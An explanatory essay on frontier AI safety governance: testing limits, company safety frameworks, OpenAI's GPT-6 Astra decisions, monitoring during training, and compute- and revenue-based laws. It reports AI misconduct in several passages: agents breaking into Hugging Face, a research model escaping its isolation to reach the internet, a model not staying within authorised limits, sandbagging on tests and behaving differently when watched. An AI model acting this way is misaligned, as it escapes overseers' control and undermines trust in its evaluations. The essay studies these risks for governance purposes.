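They accept that tests could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse. Testers need to find only what an attacker could find, not everything a model can do, and a developer can give them advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. But this works only if attackers can't steal the weights, and even good testers may be less capable than a hostile state.

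Misalignment is harder to test for, because the model might use abilities that no tester has discovered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Testers can place a model in a situation where it seems able to cause harm unobserved and see what it does. Bad behaviour would reveal a problem, but the model might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

Barnett and Thiergart are also sceptical about predicting the abilities of future models. Under their policies, companies often look for an early warning, a less dangerous ability that should appear before the dangerous one. The warning could come too late if the gap between the two is smaller than expected, or not at all if both appear together. OpenAI relied on a similar inference in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run and studied smaller ones first. Studying smaller runs can reveal problems they share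 with larger ones, but not problems that begin only at the larger scale.

In cybersecurity, the warnings have mostly worked so far. Models' results on AISI's tests improved in stages, which gave governments and companies at least some time to react. Tests can also sometimes support an upper bound on what a model can do. Hardly anyone believes that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a hidden ability to cause a catastrophe, because it fails at tasks far easier than any dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart's objection matters most for models close to a capability threshold, because better tools could be enough to take them past it.

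An unreliable test can give good reason to investigate the models it flags but little assurance that the others are safe. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, a test might flag 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 150 flagged models, 40 percent would be dangerous, four times the original share. Of the 850 that pass, 4.7 percent would still be dangerous. That is less than half the original share, but far above the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk.

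Barnett and Thiergart largely agree that the alarms are worth having. They say that tests can show the latest point at which somebody must act, and their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), recommends testing even when the assumptions behind the tests are doubtful. But they oppose using a pass as proof of safety. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, such as that testers have considered every important route to harm, and to have outside experts review the reasons for believing them. If the reasons are inadequate, they think development should stop.

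Barnett and Thiergart also think nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would probably stop frontier development now. People who reject that outcome have to accept a system without the evidence of safety they would ideally want. Littlewood and Strigini described the same choice for critical software, which society can keep out of use, use with limited confidence, or hold to a looser requirement in its early years. They thought a looser requirement should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers should not hide it by claiming more than their evidence could prove.

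## What do developers promise to do at each level of capability?

So far the companies that build frontier models have mostly set that requirement themselves. Many publish a framework, a policy that names the abilities they consider dangerous and describes what they will do if a model acquires one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve such policies. In September 2026 OpenAI had to apply its own policy to a model at the highest level of danger it had defined.

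### From a named danger to a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the earliest frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three and found much the same commitments in each. The companies planned to test for a model's full abilities, typically during training and before and after release, and to halt development or release if their safeguards were inadequate.

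The cycle starts when a company names a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI adds an ability to this list only if it can measure the ability and see a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because the harm did not fit this definition.

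Next the company sets thresholds. OpenAI has two for each ability: High, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical, where it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In AI research, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024, perhaps four weeks.

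OpenAI first tests a model with automated exercises whose pass marks are set in advance. It runs them on a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If doubts remain, the company can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and classifies the model. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also receives a report that lists each way the severe harm could happen, the safeguards against it, and how well they worked in tests. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose narrower conditions, such as giving the model only to users the company trusts. OpenAI's management makes the decision, and a committee of its board oversees that decision.

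A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. For each Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version does not define that standard.

### The three frameworks compared

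Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company councils must review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, relies on published roadmaps of planned safeguards and regular reports on its models' risks.

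| | Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of ability in areas such as weapons and AI research | High and Critical, in three areas | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| When a model reaches one | Anthropic assesses the danger in a risk report and plans safeguards in a roadmap | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | The company prepares a response plan |
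| If safeguards are not ready | No promise to pause alone | High: no release. Critical: development halts | The 2024 version set conditions for a halt |
| Who reviews the decision | The board and an outside trust, for high-risk cases (2025 version) | An internal advisory group and a board committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |

OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of the three, but the halt ends when OpenAI itself decides that its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind leaves much of its response to a plan that it writes after the alert. Outsiders can learn from the three policies which abilities worry the companies, but would find it much harder to predict what any company would do about a particular model.

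### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing several days of internal tests and expert judgment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company stopped its internal work with Astra until the model could run under stricter security.

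The attack on Hugging Face had happened less than a month earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited both events as its reasons for slowing down. It had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at the company, said staff could not continue until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

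After more tests, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a positive finding on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

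*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a limited group received Astra's strongest cyber tools. Everyone else got a version whose safeguards could mistake legitimate work for an attack, even work unrelated to security. When the safeguards flagged an action, a ChatGPT user might have to approve it before the model continued, but the task would stop for a business using the model through its own software.

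OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable new product and resumed only after adding safeguards. The release came four weeks after the first warning, which is sooner than the words "halt further development" might suggest. The framework contained no Critical standard to compare those safeguards with, so OpenAI presumably had to decide what would be good enough while it was preparing the launch.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Astra went on sale sixteen days later under the old version, and no new one seems to have appeared by the end of November.

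In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The two models were probably in the same capability class, yet OpenAI sold one and shelved the other because they differed in propensity. OpenAI's thresholds determined how closely it examined the models, but its decision on GPT-6.1 depended on how the model behaved. The company later published safety reports on another version, GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these reports cover tests of whether agents get around explicit prohibitions, mislead users about obstacles, or obey unauthorised requests from other agents.

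### Why classify a model upward when the tests are unclear?

OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical more than three weeks before deciding that it was, as its framework allows. The company regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, so a borderline score suggests that the real ability could be above the threshold. Under the framework, staff must also start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to reach a threshold, before any formal finding.

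The arithmetic usually favours caution. Let $p$ be the chance that the model really is Critical, $c$ the cost of extra safeguards and delay, and $L$ the loss those safeguards would prevent if it is. Classifying the model upward pays when

$$pL > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a delay costs \$500 million and the safeguards would prevent \$50 billion of damage, a 1 percent chance of that damage is enough to justify the delay. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the damage, the chance has to be 2 percent. A company can also lower the classification later if the precaution proves unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack or recover stolen weights.

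But a developer can rarely rule anything out. If it puts every uncertain model in the top class, that class no longer separates the models that need the most attention from the rest.

Strict consequences can also discourage honest classification. A company that would have to stop all work on a Critical model has a strong financial reason not to classify a model as Critical. OpenAI may have found it easier to be open about Astra because it expected to release the model fairly soon anyway. Milder consequences may lead to more candid classifications, but they also restrain the company less.

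### Safety reviews before and during training

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It said it was still working on a framework to formalise these practices.

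*Safety cases for frontier AI* had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to justify building a system as well as releasing it. OpenAI's guidelines partly follow Feakins and colleagues' recommendation to start early. Reinforcement learning normally comes after a model has learned from huge amounts of text, so a safety case written at that point is too late to influence which text the model learned from.

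In November the company explained how it now divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before a model can move to the next.

- In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model on isolated computers with no live internet connection. Teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that staff can find the weak points.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work. They can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
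- In external deployment, customers and the public can use it.

OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it has less reason to trust the model. Later it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding software. It has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

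OpenAI requires a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reports that the system checks every piece of text a model produces, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. If that means 20 percent on top of the computing being monitored, a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 17 percent less of that work, since $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that bases safeguards on estimated ability can fail in this way, because the models that most need the safeguards may be the ones the company has underestimated.

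The monitors work best if a model writes out its reasoning honestly, because a model that states its intention to cheat is much easier to catch. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* admits that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Safety cases that depend on monitoring may therefore weaken just as the company needs them more.

Tests of behaviour can also be inaccurate. In the study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being tested. But the models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use. Such tests may therefore be good enough to identify the safer of two models, even if they misstate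 how often either one misbehaves.

The reviews are also mostly internal. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves open how often that happens. It is bringing in outside evaluators with deeper access, but they will report on parts of the process and not decide whether a model can advance.

### Pauses and the call for a slower pace

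On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, agreement between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition with a title similar to that of Amodei's essay.

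Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get around its isolation and reach the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

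These pauses show that a company under heavy competition can stop for a while even when no law requires it, though nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for a year. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 5 percent in 11 days and 23 percent in six weeks, so pauses this short would have delayed the next doubling only slightly even if all progress had stopped, which is unlikely. They were useful mainly because they gave staff time to repair specific faults.

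OpenAI complains that it made these decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, and that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki called on 22 November for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before each new threshold. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, with limits that can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold, and that the first threshold depend on whether developers can still monitor their models.

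Such thresholds need a common scale. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ pieces

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

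Perplexity is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which ability will be dangerous. But it is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges in the report that InfoCom relays. Suppose one model processes a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one quarter, while another splits the same word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one half. Both predict the word equally well, since a half times a half is a quarter, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. OpenAI has published its results over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

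Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. It would miss gains from better tools too, such as those the Naptime project gave GPT-4 Turbo, because tools leave the underlying model unchanged. A perplexity threshold could therefore be an additional trigger for review, but it would be a poor replacement for tests of particular dangers.

### Do the promises bend under pressure?

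Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 promise to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this change in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied in an exchange published on thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic influences the industry by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company stays at the frontier. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made in the past year. It had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June,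 and Amodei thinks it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

The case for flexibility is that a company pausing alone may do little to reduce the risk. Suppose two equally advanced companies face a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if both continue, 9 percent if only one pauses, and 2 percent if both do. A company that pauses alone gives up its position and influence to lower the risk by one percentage point, so it could reasonably want an agreement first.

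But if each company promises to pause only when it has a clear lead, neither will pause while they are level, and the risk stays at 10 percent. The promise also applies mainly when a company gives up little by pausing. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that when companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards across the industry could weaken together. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules for models it uses internally.

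The delayed release of Mythos supports Amodei, since it shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices without a binding promise. Mowshowitz agrees that many of the company's choices involved sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. However, a record of good decisions can't fully replace the old pledge. Employees, rivals and governments could cite the pledge before Anthropic acted, but they can judge a flexible policy only afterward.

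OpenAI may also reduce its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to flexibility, but two companies that each stay slightly above the other's falling standard could still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

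A framework also depends on the people who apply it. OpenAI's policy allows any employee to report a suspected violation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety staff OpenAI dismissed, wrote in an open letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the safety-case programme. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges, in a lawsuit filed in November, that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

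### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups and supported each of the 780 resulting judgments with a quotation and a reason that readers can check. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

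They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company could achieve just by copying the best parts of its rivals' policies. It combines the best score any company earned on each criterion. If one company scores 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60, their averages are 45 and 40, but the ceiling is 70, the average of 80 and 60.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
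|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance suggests that companies could improve quickly there, since other industries already know how to organise audits and assign responsibility. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Even the highest scores for risk analysis are low, perhaps because researchers are still working out the methods.

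No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this limit as a probability and severity of harm, and to enforce it with pairs of measurable triggers. For instance, a company might promise that if its model doubles how often beginners complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, its safeguards will block at least 99 of 100 attempts by outside testers to extract harmful advice. Most frameworks instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and in many the company wrote that it "may consider" a pause. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet identified.

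The grades, including Anthropic's 34 percent, measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the judgments are subjective. The criteria came from a benchmark whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the assessors, and a different group might have chosen other criteria. The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's new reviews. Removing the pause pledge would probably lower Anthropic's score, because one of the benchmark's criteria is a commitment to pause when controls are inadequate.

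Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. The Astra case supports that view. OpenAI's thresholds led its staff to stop, investigate and add protections, but the published text gave outsiders little basis for judging whether those protections were enough.

Vague wording may also help developers legally. California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments to break, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It still bases its overall approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, on the *Preparedness Framework*.

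## Which systems do governments single out, and what must their makers do?

A company can decide case by case which of its models need special treatment, but lawmakers have to specify in advance whom a law covers. They therefore need a trigger, a fact about a system or its maker that makes stricter duties apply. So far they have mostly used the computing power that went into a model, the money its developer earns or spends, and the model's measured ability to do harm.

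### Computing power as a first filter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, engineers estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used to process each piece of text, and $D$ is the number of pieces in the training data. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

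A model trained with between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP would face extra duties in Europe but not in California. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same label to a model below that threshold. American state laws set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, a figure from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

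Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for this kind of trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can calculate how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and data centres. The threshold also spares small firms because reaching it is expensive. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs \$2 an hour, reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about \$14 million and reaching $10^{26}$ about \$140 million. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine, and to choose safeguards after seeing the results.

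Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. She pointed to Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that performed worse than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, released a year later. By the formula above, training Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Better data explains part of such gains. Tools and longer reasoning also improve performance while adding little to training compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the field and combine several measures of risk.

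Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect guide, but they disagree about how often a dangerous model will appear below the compute threshold. Since 2024 the evidence has shifted in favour of Hooker's view. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models. The formula gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for R1's base model, a third of the European threshold. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. The Naptime project's gains with GPT-4 Turbo came from better tools and required no further training.

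Over time, a fixed compute threshold can miss capable models and capture ones that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first appears at $10^{26}$ FLOP needs only $10^{25}$ a little over two years later, so a model with that ability can fall below the threshold in the American laws. Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on training, and models behind the frontier also exceed the thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

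A developer can also try to stay under the compute threshold, for example by training a very large model, using it to generate training data for a small one, and counting only the compute used to train the small one. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but nobody counts the compute a model uses after it is deployed.

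Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set the minimum level of scrutiny, never the maximum. That seems right, so a law needs some other way to reach a small but dangerous model. Europe has one, because the Commission can add models. California has no equivalent, although a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027.

### Revenue and spending

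California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies some duties to every developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only to those that also had more than \$500 million in revenue the year before. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, had almost the same design, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

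Revenue is easy to verify and identifies companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory might raise billions from investors and build a frontier model before it has a product to sell. A company that gives its model's weights away may earn little even if millions of people download them. Revenue figures can also be out of date, because the law uses the previous year's. California counts affiliates' revenue too, because a company could try to move its sales into a subsidiary.

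The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, is meant to close the gap for investor-funded developers. It would classify a developer above $10^{26}$ FLOP as "large" if it has revenue above \$50 million and has spent at least \$1 billion on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The thresholds for "very large" are \$5 billion in revenue and \$10 billion in AI spending. A developer with \$60 million in revenue and \$2 billion in AI spending would be large under this bill but not in California. With no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier under both, however much it spent.

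These laws apply their strictest duties only to developers that meet every test, which keeps the burden low but misses more of the developers that need scrutiny. Suppose a compute test and a revenue test each catch 80 percent of the developers that need scrutiny and 10 percent of the rest, and that their errors are unrelated. A rule that applies only to developers meeting both tests would catch 64 percent of those that need scrutiny and 1 percent of the rest. A rule that applies to developers meeting either test would catch 96 percent and 19 percent. The either-test rule is probably better for a duty that takes little effort, such as reporting an accident. The choice is harder for an annual audit, which is expensive.

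### Measuring ability directly

For cyberattacks, the United States government uses a more direct trigger based on a model's measured ability. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability within 60 days, or by 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".

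A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to its first trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Thirty days is enough for automated tests. If the government extended the scheme to biology, however, 30 days would be too short for a study like the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, which took eight weeks.

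This trigger can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss, and it can take account of tools. But it tests only what a model can do in computer security, so it misses other dangers and doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted. It also misses any developer that doesn't take part. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train a model to it, though a developer could still submit a version with poor tools and get a low score. The benchmark will also need to be updated constantly. Britain's AI Security Institute nearly ran out of hard enough cyber tasks in the spring, and if the same happened to a classified test, outsiders wouldn't know.

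In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already work with the agencies and take no money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would use up time in an already tight 30-day window, but Liu's point is strong because nobody else can inspect the benchmark.

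### What follows once a system is caught

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or that the Commission adds | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Binding since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
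| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with more duties above \$500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million per violation |
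| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to California's | Binding law passed in 2026, with no record of enforcement yet |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | Binds federal agencies. Voluntary for developers, with no penalty |
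| White House Accord | Companies that sign | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary, with no penalty |

Trump and six technology companies signed the Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies promised to monitor their models both during training and after release, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. The Accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. The companies made these commitments before the government had defined "Super Intelligence". In a separate order the same day, Trump asked officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

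The EU and California both require developers to assess a model's dangers, write down how they will handle them and report when something goes wrong, but neither requires permission before release. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. California's maximum is \$1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in its top tier.

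Enforcement has barely begun. No court seems to have ruled yet on California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the Act's rules for systemic risk.

Small differences in wording can decide whether the public learns about an accident. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops that condition (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a similar loss of control would probably fall outside this part of California's definition but inside the federal one. Both definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but METR and Redwood found little sign of that in the Hugging Face attack.

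### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Governments write these rules while experts still disagree about the danger, so they face the evidence dilemma described earlier. Acting early is riskier when it means passing a law, because a rule that doesn't work can be hard to remove. California responds by making companies produce the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

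A calculation shows when this works. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it does \$30 billion of damage in the first year, after which everyone can see the problem. Imposing strict rules now would prevent the damage and cost \$10 billion. Waiting a year and imposing the rules only if the danger proves real costs $0.2 \times (30 + 10) = 8$ billion on average. Adding a \$1 billion reporting law that reveals within six months whether the danger is real lowers the average total to $1 + 0.2 \times (15 + 10) = 6$ billion, the lowest of the three.

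If the first year's damage would be \$100 billion, immediate regulation becomes the cheapest option. Its average cost is still \$10 billion, compared with \$13 billion for the reporting law and \$22 billion for waiting. So the case for gathering evidence first depends on having time to use it. The calculation also assumes that the reports reveal the truth.

Critics of self-policing doubt that assumption. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and decides how specific to make it. The law does not require an outside audit, so verification depends mostly on incident reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does include outside auditors, but each company chooses its own.

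Ziosi and the other authors accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They also think the state's early choices, such as how detailed it expects frameworks to be, will matter for years. The report discloses that one of the authors has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, and they are a reason for the state to build its own expertise.

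Industry groups worry more about the burden of regulation. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued in December that differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from a state altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples included states that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed to perform them.

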